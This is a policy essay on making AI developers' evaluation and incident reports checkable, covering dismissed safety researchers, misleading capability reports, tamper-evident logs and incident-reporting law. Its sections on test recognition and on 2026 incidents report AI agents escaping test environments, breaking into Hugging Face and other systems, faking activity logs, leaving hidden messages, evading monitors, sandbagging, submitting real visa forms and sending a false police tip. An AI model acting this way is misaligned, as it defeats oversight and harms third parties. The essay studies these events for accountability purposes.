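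On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports that the company had accused them of mishandling sensitive information, some of which may have gone to an outside AI safety organization. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October and that OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day.

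OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company gave no further details.

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The letter warned that OpenAI's communications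 about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. It urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak even when the recipient is a trusted evaluator, because details of a security failure could help attackers. But OpenAI has not said what the researchers shared or which policy they broke, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule was reasonable or whether the company applied it fairly.

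Even if the researchers' account is entirely correct, SB 53's protections might not cover them. METR is neither a government authority nor a manager or colleague, so SB 53 doesn't protect an employee for giving METR information. The employee must also be reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act, and neither side has publicly described the communications with METR as such a report.

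Illinois has the same gap, which is more serious there because the state will depend on outside auditors. The Senate's version doesn't list the auditor among the people employees may safely disclose information to. If an auditor asked whether a summary had left out a bad test result, an employee who answered honestly might have less protection than one who called the Attorney General. Legislators could fix this by adding the auditor to the list and giving auditors the right to interview staff in private.

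Fear among the remaining staff could also weaken detection. Suppose ten employees know about a hidden test result, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 18%. If a dismissal halves each person's chance of reporting, the combined chance falls to just under 10%. If the regulator can impose a $900 million fine, hiding a $100 million problem is profitable only when the chance of detection is below about 11%. The dismissal would therefore make the lie profitable, even if every tip led to the full fine.

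## Reporting dangerous capability evaluations so that they can be checked

An auditor or employee can show that a report is false only if its claims are specific enough to compare with the company's records. The claim that a model gives novices "no meaningful help" is so vague that it would be hard to prove wrong. If the report instead says that the model succeeded in 3 of 50 attempts at a specified laboratory task, an auditor can check that figure against the transcripts of those attempts, provided the company saved them.

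### How a true report can mislead

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone with basic training grow a dangerous virus. Its staff choose a set of questions, pick a version of the model, run the test, score the answers and compare the score with a threshold. Someone then writes a paragraph about the result for the system card. Staff can make the model look less dangerous at any of these steps without writing anything false.

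The format of a test's questions can change how two models compare. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1. It had used a multiple-choice version with one right answer per question. SecureBio, the nonprofit that wrote the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier version may have been unable to register the improvement. OpenAI was open about the format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method.

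A score also means little without a comparison. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

Safeguards can lower a model's score on a capability test by making it withhold answers it knows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a 60-question test of the practical know-how needed to create a biological threat. Astra scored 63.33%, well below the 80% threshold, but it had refused many of the questions or deliberately answered them only in part. When OpenAI counted those responses as successes, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI published both figures and relied on the higher one, which is an upper bound because Astra might have got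 some of those questions wrong. If a developer published only the lower figure, its report would be accurate, but readers would wrongly conclude that the threshold had been ruled out.

To keep refusals from lowering a model's score, a developer can test a "helpful-only" copy trained not to refuse, but that training can damage other abilities. Astra's ordinary version scored 0.40 on a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, while a helpful-only version scored 0.35. A careful developer tests both versions and reports the higher score, as OpenAI did.

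The version of a model that staff test may also differ from the one that customers get. Early versions are often less capable, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). A developer that tests in March and continues training until May may therefore release a more dangerous model than the one it describes.

Weak elicitation is harder to spot, because a developer can truthfully write "We found no evidence of this ability" whether it tested for one afternoon or six weeks. *STREAM* cites research showing that tools, better prompting and similar aids can each raise a model's scores to the level of a much larger model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. OpenAI likewise calls its results a lower bound on what Astra can do.

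Finally, a company can move the threshold. If a model scores 62% against a limit of 60%, staff may decide, sometimes rightly, that the test was flawed and adopt a new one. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test partly because some unfinished versions of Astra had inferred from a variable name containing "single_true" that each question had exactly one right answer. OpenAI still published Astra's results on the retired test. It calls the thresholds on its newer biology tests preliminary and expects to change them. Astra fell short of all of them, so their exact values do not yet matter. If a later model passed one and OpenAI then raised that threshold, outsiders would need a dated record of the reason.

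### Two true reports about the same model

The number of attempts can change a report's message completely. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a model that succeeds 5% of the time, 50 attempts give 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if p = 5% | If p = 1% |
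|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 87% |

If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, its developer could accurately report either that it "fails 95% of the time" or that it "can complete the task". A developer that made only ten attempts would have a 60% chance of seeing no success, and could then write that the model never succeeded in testing.

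Irregular, a security company, gave Astra ten long hacking exercises. Astra solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. OpenAI's card includes both numbers.

Whether the average or the maximum score matters more depends on whether an attacker can tell which attempt succeeded. A hacker can let a model try 50 times and see which attempt breaks in, so the maximum is the better guide. A novice with 50 sets of instructions for growing a virus can't tell which one works without doing the laboratory work, so the average is more useful. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to usually be the most informative figures, and note that even one dangerous answer can have serious consequences.

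The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. But a model that averages 5% across 20 tasks might always solve one task and never solve the other 19. Fifty attempts at each task would then solve no more tasks than one attempt would. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the developer reports results for each task.

### When the model recognizes a test

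A developer can avoid all these mistakes and still publish a wrong result, because models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can search that text for remarks about a test.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found such remarks in 41.1% of its samples from Astra at one high reasoning-effort setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days to test. It told OpenAI that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, or whether it reliably does what its developers intend.

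Other developers report the same problem. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of roughly 9% in one test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Such rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. Anthropic adds in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model does not always put its awareness into words. Counting remarks therefore gives only a minimum rate of awareness.

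It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes what models do. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since some scenes may both look more like tests and be easier to handle safely. The study found no systematic effect on outcomes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes mixed results from experiments that inserted or removed thoughts about testing. In one experiment, the change affected how often models acted covertly, while in another it had at most small effects on their answers.

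OpenAI tried to separate real improvement from the effect of test awareness by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra produced 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also more often showed awareness of being tested (9.6% of tasks against 2.8%). When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed awareness, Astra still produced about 57% fewer. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness might.

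A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises that seemed to have an open internet connection. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and AISI could not tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody can be hurt, the result overstates the danger.

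Most of this evidence concerns how models behave rather than what they are able to do. The main worry for dangerous capability evaluations is sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag when told to, and could evade monitors built to catch it, but this is not evidence that Astra sandbags unprompted.

California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably protect a developer misled by such a model. The protection should be weaker for a developer that knew its model had recognized half the tests and wrote only that the model "behaved safely". *The Evaluation Differential* proposes TRACE, an audit procedure that narrows the safety claim when a model may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. A developer might then claim only that the model behaved safely in tests it showed no sign of recognizing.

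### What published reports leave out

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts to draw up STREAM, a checklist for reports on tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria cover the purpose of a test, how staff built and graded it, elicitation, results, comparison with humans, and interpretation. Most criteria have a minimum level and a level for full credit. On elicitation, for example, a developer meets the minimum by listing its methods and tools, but full credit requires close detail, including limits on computing time and how staff designed the prompts.

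Reed and colleagues applied 23 of the criteria to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report met 16 of them at least partly, but individual tests did much worse. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best-documented one in the Opus report met 11 of 23. No report gave a sample question or full details of elicitation. None specified what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, so a reader could not tell whether any result would have changed the company's conclusions.

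These were among the most detailed reports available, so the study probably overstates the quality of the industry's reporting. But all three came out before STREAM existed, and the Astra card shows that some practices have improved since. OpenAI used the easier version of SecureBio's virology test in its o3 report, but for Astra it used the harder one and gave the experts' scores.

Broader surveys support this. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 developers and judged that readers could directly verify only 21% of them from the accompanying material. The sample is small and the scoring system is Chaudhury's own. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that a Cambridge-led team found formal safety and evaluation documents for only four of 30 leading AI agents, which are systems that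 carry out tasks by themselves. Outside testing doesn't necessarily provide the missing information. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little about their methods.

A complete report can still describe a poor test. STREAM grades only the reporting. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that combines evaluation records from many sources, warns that developers may present high completeness scores as proof of quality. Complete reporting still helps, because an expert who reads that staff spent one afternoon on elicitation can discount the result.

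### The missing risk tiers

A dispute over OpenAI's recent system cards shows how hard it is to enforce promises that a company writes for itself. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that California's SB 53 requires. It covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year.

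According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a risk tier for any of them. A watchdog stressed the lack of an assessment for loss of control, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a testing environment. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance, that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that a newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulations.

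OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly supports each side. It says that the company estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which does not commit it to publishing a tier for every model. It sets out no tiers for manipulation and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. But it also says that OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under its framework. If OpenAI made that assessment for Astra, it had to publish a summary, and if it didn't make one, it may have departed from its framework.

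A reader can work out the tier for two of the risks. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks and "High" for biology under the older framework, and those definitions closely match Tier 3 and Tier 2 in the new one. A reader can't do the same for loss of control, where the right tier is also least obvious. Tier 2 covers a model that can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. According to the Astra card, the model can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. A published tier would have shown whether OpenAI judged this to be reliable evasion. The card has long sections on alignment and monitoring, so OpenAI disclosed much of the evidence but not that conclusion.

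The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI answered that the model didn't need certain extra safeguards because they applied only when high cyber risk was combined with the ability to work independently for long periods. Fortune (2026) reported that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI may have meant this all along, but outsiders can't tell whether wording that first appears alongside the result clarifies the old threshold or sets a new one.

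### What a checkable report would contain

The table shows how a developer might report an invented test of help with virus culture.

| Item | Example entry | What its absence could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The tested copy is identical to the released one | Abilities added by later training |
| Safeguards | Filters off; results for both the ordinary and helpful-only copies | Refusals that look like ignorance |
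| Elicitation effort | Two specialists for six weeks; web search and coding tools; two hours per attempt | A half-hearted test |
| All runs | 20 tasks, 50 attempts each, with successes listed by task; three crashed runs included | Selected results |
| Prior threshold | Concern if any task exceeds 10%; set on 1 March, before testing | A limit moved after the result |
| Test recognition | The model mentioned a test in 12% of attempts; scores with and without them | Behavior that occurs only in tests |
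| Retained logs | Full transcripts and settings kept for five years | Results that nobody can verify |
| Deviations | Two tasks dropped because of errors in the answer key; scores with and without them | Changes made to improve the result |

STREAM already covers most of this, but its checklist omits test recognition and log retention. The last row should also include corrections made after publication. OpenAI keeps a dated change log for the Astra card, where it reported, for example, that it had revised some health scores because staff had set up the original test wrongly. California does not require such a log, so a developer could replace figures without disclosing the change.

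A fixed form would also keep regulators from receiving large amounts of undigested material, as patent examiners do. The form needs only a page or two per test, and developers that keep proper records will already have the information.

### Registering tests in advance

A developer can prove that it set a threshold before seeing the result by filing its plan in advance with a regulator or another outside body. Medical researchers and social scientists do this routinely. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, even though it found that the choice of scoring method alone can create or reverse a result. The study shows that the practice is feasible, because it registered its own analysis in advance, including the largest difference it would treat as no difference (two percentage points).

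*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes registering the types of harm, the sampling method, the decision rule, and how rare a behavior the test should be able to detect. The last determines how many attempts the developer needs. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success requires 59 attempts if the model succeeds 5% of the time, and 299 if it succeeds 1% of the time. A developer that registered a 1% target and then made 20 attempts would have visibly broken its plan.

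Registration can allow changes while making them visible, so that the developer has to explain them. This addresses the main objection to registration, which is that staff can't foresee everything. Nobody at OpenAI, for example, would have planned for a variable name that gave away the number of right answers.

A more serious weakness is that a developer could try its tests privately, then register only those its model passes. Registration works best when the developer registers its plan before the model is finished, or when an outside body chooses some of the tests.

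### Running the tests again

Government institutes can test a model themselves. In late 2024, the British institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The developers took part voluntarily. The EU's AI Office is the only regulator that both receives reports under the new laws and has an express power to evaluate a model.

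A second test can serve two purposes that call for different methods. To find out whether a developer reported honestly, the institute should copy the original test exactly, with the same model version, tools, prompts and number of attempts. To find out whether the developer tried hard enough to elicit the model's capabilities, it should use its own best methods. If it used only its own methods and got a higher score, it couldn't tell whether the developer had lied or had elicited the capabilities poorly.

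The developer's and the institute's results can differ by chance. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, an institute that makes 20 attempts has a 36% chance of seeing no success, so one failed replication proves little. But if the developer reports no successes in 200 attempts and the institute gets ten in 200 under the same conditions, the institute has good reason to ask for the original transcripts, because a model with a 5% success rate has less than a 1 in 25,000 chance of failing all 200 attempts.

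Repeat tests can also confirm that a report was sound. SecureBio gave its virology questions to a pre-release copy of Astra, which scored 57.8%, leaving out the questions it refused. That result falls between OpenAI's own two scores on SecureBio's questions, which were 55.78% with refusals counted as failures and 63.11% with refusals counted as successes.

The main obstacle to checking developers' reports is limited access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can hardly confirm a report on internal use without access to the models and the systems around them, but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead. That seems too optimistic, because an honest report could do a developer great harm and California's fines are small. As a hopeful precedent, the paper notes that METR has assessed the risks of internal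 use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which let it examine their strongest internal models.

### Logs that reveal tampering

An institute can't repeat every test, and it can't repeat any test of a model version that the developer has deleted. When it can't repeat a test, saved records become the main evidence, and they are useful only if the developer can't secretly edit them. Drug inspectors similarly compare reports with raw laboratory data.

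A mathematical tool called a hash function makes editing detectable. It turns any file into a short string of characters, which serves as a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct another file that matches the old one. A tamper-evident log works as follows:

1. After the first attempt, the computer saves the transcript and calculates its fingerprint.
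2. After each later attempt, it calculates a new fingerprint from the new transcript together with the previous fingerprint.
3. At the end of each day, the developer sends the latest fingerprint to the regulator.

If someone later deletes attempt 7 of 50, every fingerprint from that point on will no longer match, including the one the regulator holds. The regulator doesn't need to see any transcripts until it has a reason to inspect them. Web browsers already use public logs based on the same idea to catch wrongly issued security certificates.

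The method proves that nobody changed a record after the developer sent the fingerprint, but not that the record was true or complete when it was logged. A developer could run a test with worrying results on a computer outside the system and never log it. To catch this, an auditor could compare the log with the registered plan and with the company's records of computing use. If the plan listed 50 attempts and the log showed only 38, the developer would need to explain the difference. An employee who remembered the 12 missing attempts could also point to the discrepancy as evidence.

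Fingerprints can also help with other items on the form. A fingerprint of the model's weights would show whether the institute received the version that the developer tested. A fingerprint of a test plan would let a developer register the plan without revealing the questions. Short entries need random text added before fingerprinting, because otherwise anyone could compute the fingerprints of "0 of 50", "1 of 50" and so on until one matched.

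### Keeping hazardous details secret

Some of this material is dangerous. A transcript of a successful biological test may contain instructions that would help an attacker, and a list of methods that defeated a model's safeguards would help people misuse the model. OpenAI withheld the names of the products in which Astra found unknown security flaws because the makers might not have fixed the flaws yet. Publishing test questions also spoils the test, since later models may learn the answers in training.

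But much of what reports omit, such as the number of attempts, the version tested, the date of the threshold and the count of refusals, would teach an attacker very little. Even when test questions must stay secret, a developer can often publish one redacted example. Anthropic's Opus 4 report described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but included none of them, and Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether the questions called for simple facts or complex planning.

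For details that really are dangerous, STREAM recommends that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The statement should be specific, because readers learn far more from "We reviewed all 1,000 transcripts and confirm the success counts" than from "We reviewed the evaluation". The statement is only as reliable as the body that signs it, which is a reason to prefer a government institute to a firm that the developer chose and pays.

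*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) considers how much to show outside evaluators. With full transcripts, they can verify results and spot faulty methods, but the transcripts could leak or an evaluator could misuse them. The paper suggests redacting sensitive passages that aren't central to the result and restricting who can see the riskiest reports. An inspector could also read the material on the developer's premises. The inspector, not the company, should then choose which transcripts to open. A random sample of 50 out of 1,000 would expose few secrets. If the company had miscounted or falsified 10% of the 1,000 transcripts, there would be more than a 99% chance that the sample included at least one of those.

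## Reporting safety incidents

Safety incidents are unplanned, so a developer can't register them in advance as it can an evaluation. The staff who first notice an incident may not understand it for weeks. In 2026, AI agents from several developers entered outside systems during tests, and governments learned of most of these incidents from the companies' voluntary announcements or from the victims.

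### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first warning signs to late May, when an internal team saw agents exchanging messages through a shared software service and reaching the internet, neither of which the test allowed. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed that service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed the gaps it knew about and let testing resume. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know the agents were using the service to communicate.

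KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It told the public on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff made the connection on 20 July, and the company announced its role on 21 July.

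Accounts conflict on who first noticed OpenAI's loss of control. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit over these events, states that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. OpenAI's July announcement credited its own security team with the discovery. This affects any reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident.

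In June, an OpenAI agent had also breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not hear of it until September. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

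Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes other cases, disclosed in October, that involved no hacking. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and they criticized the delay.

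The Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of the full set. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports the suit's claim that the company had disclosed only 28. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how many of these cases were serious. The state obtained the total only after opening an investigation in September. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the state had served OpenAI with a subpoena by 2 October.

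### Why California did not require a report

According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The site also quotes a statement from the office that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in essentially the same way, so their laws would have led to the same result had they been in force.

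Three of the definition's four categories require an injury, a death or a catastrophe, and the breach caused none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) divides this category into three elements and finds each uncertain.

One requirement is that the agents used deception against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena noted in July that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, the outside investigators later found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. That is strong evidence of deception, but the investigators published it on 26 August, 16 days after Snow testified.

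The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. This requirement is probably met, because OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack targets inside a closed environment and did not intend them to leave it.

Finally, the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". This is the hardest element to satisfy, and a reasonable official could have decided it either way. Arnold and Llerena point out that the breach caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, which is far below the statute's 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. But SB 53 expressly includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of a developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen. This event involved both, and OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot".

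The deeper fault is that a developer has no duty to report an event until it knows how serious the event is. Often nobody can know that without an investigation, and Arnold and Llerena argue that reports exist to produce such information. A developer that investigates less will also find it easier to conclude, sincerely, that it has nothing to report.

The European rules come closer to covering the breach. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Fischer and Presta report that the EU's AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but they doubt that the AI Act required OpenAI to report at all. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding.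 The voluntary Code of Practice gives companies that sign it five days to report a serious breach involving their model. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI's deadline was 25 July.

A third kind of definition comes from voluntary federal guidance published in October. It covers a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and thereby compromises the limits or oversight its operator had set. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if the main cause was an outsider manipulating the agent.

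| Definition | What it covers | Does the Hugging Face breach fit? |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Injury, death or catastrophe; or deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed; California officials said no |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Probably not |
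| EU Code of Practice | The same, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Yes |
| Federal guidance | Uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls | Yes |

### Choices in designing the duty

Few people now defend the American definition as it stands. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it a month after the breach, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. GovAI's brief, written by Zaheed Kara and dated 18 September 2026, makes seven recommendations to American and European policymakers:

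- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways to establish whose agent did something;
- specify what data developers must preserve;
- pilot safe harbors, to encourage early and candid reports;
- require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do, and share the lessons across the industry.

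#### Harm or near miss

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Hoefer gives the standard argument for collecting them: near misses can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident reveals what failed once. Suppose each loss of control has a 1% chance of injuring someone, and a developer has 80 of them. The chance that none injures anyone is 0.99^80, or about 45%. If the developer had to report only incidents that caused harm, that would also be the chance that the state received no report of any of the 80.

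The unauthorized messages were a near miss that came before the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI had reported them in late May, other developers could have searched their own systems for the same behavior. Several found break-ins by their agents only after OpenAI's announcement in July.

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, argues for keeping near-miss reports voluntary. The potential volume of reports is a good reason to be careful about requiring them. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena note, so a duty to report every attempt could overwhelm a small agency. According to Ziosi and colleagues, one of the choices California must make in implementing SB 53 is how to triage incident information.

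Lawmakers can limit the volume of reports while keeping reporting mandatory. A developer could promptly report any case in which an agent entered a system outside its assigned environment, disabled monitoring or falsified records. It could count lesser cases, such as a model that cheated on a coding task inside its test, and send the totals every quarter. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest periodic reports that companies may aggregate. They add that short reports can cover a wide range of events, and that lawmakers can reserve narrow definitions for duties that demand more work.

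#### Internal tests or public use

Every incident described above happened before or apart from any public release. This is likely to remain common, because developers are the first users of their own models and often turn safeguards off to measure a model's full capabilities. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, so a law that applied only from release would not have covered it. The EU's duties apply to models on the European market, so it is uncertain whether they cover such a prototype, although the commercially available GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in the breach.

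SB 53 covers internal use but excludes deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". The exclusion makes sense, because a company shouldn't have to report every deception it deliberately elicits. But a company could describe its tests so broadly that nearly any behavior falls within the design. A clearer rule would depend on where the effects occur. It would treat fooling a simulated monitor as a test result if nothing leaves the test, but treat reaching a third party's server as an incident, whatever the test was for.

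#### When the clock starts

OpenAI's chronology includes at least four dates that a lawyer could call the date of discovery. The table applies two reporting periods to each date, assuming the law covered the event.

| Starting point | Date | 15 days later | 72 hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Late May | Mid-June | Around the start of June |
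| The security team opens an incident | 5 July | 20 July | 8 July |
| Monitoring flags unusual activity | 19 July | 3 August | 22 July |
| Staff connect the agents to Hugging Face | 20 July | 4 August | 23 July |

If the 72-hour period had begun at either of the first two starting points, officials would have received a report before the attack began on 10 July. If it had begun at the last, the state would have learned nothing before the public did. A clock like the EPA's, which starts once any employee has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, would probably have started in late May. It would also have given OpenAI a reason to make sure its teams told the people in charge of security when they saw something odd.

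The false police tip shows a different weakness. Anthropic took about two months to notice the tip, then told the police soon after. If the reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, the companies that monitor their agents least get the most time. Lawmakers could require companies to review the logs of any test with internet access within a fixed period, such as 14 days, and run the deadline from when that review should have found the incident.

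Someone also needs to check that companies meet reporting deadlines. US makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA within 30 days of learning of them. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., BMJ, 2025) examined about 4.4 million reports from late 2019 to 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% of them on time, 4.5% between one and six months after learning of the event, and 9.1% after more than six months. The rest had missing or unusable dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports.

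The real record is probably worse, because the study could include only reports that companies eventually filed, and the companies themselves supplied the dates they learned of each event. Even so, researchers could measure lateness because the form asks for the date of discovery. California requires reports to give the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, so the Office of Emergency Services can't tell from a report whether it met the 15-day deadline.

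#### A quick notice, then a full account

OpenAI (2026) published its first notice about Hugging Face the day after making the connection and labeled the findings preliminary. A week later it added that the unreleased model was a research prototype and that the agents had used accounts on four other services. The late-May warning signs appeared only in the account of 26 August. The first notice was useful to other companies defending their systems, but an agency that received only that notice would have missed the most important evidence about OpenAI's oversight.

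In Australia, by contrast, OpenAI held back its notice until it had finished investigating. One report can't be both fast and complete, so Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a fuller notice would interfere with containing the problem, developers send a simple one first and a thorough report afterward. The EU's Code works this way. Its signatories update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident continues and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In the American states, the follow-up report is optional.

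Arnold and Llerena also list questions about the July breach that the public could not answer, and these would make a good outline for the second report. How hard was it to escape the test environment? What instructions and rewards did the agents have? Which safeguards were off? How long did the company take to detect the attack, and had anything similar happened before? SB 53 requires only "a short and plain statement", which could leave all of these questions unanswered.

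The first notice should go to the victim as well as the state. SB 53 doesn't require this. The message to a general inbox in Australia suggests that governments should also publish a contact for these notices. Victims can also report incidents themselves. According to the legislature's summary of SB 53, reproduced by Sidley, members of the public may report critical safety incidents through the same state mechanism as developers. But a victim often can't tell whose agent attacked it, as Hugging Face could not, so GovAI wants agents to be easier to trace.

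#### Keeping the evidence

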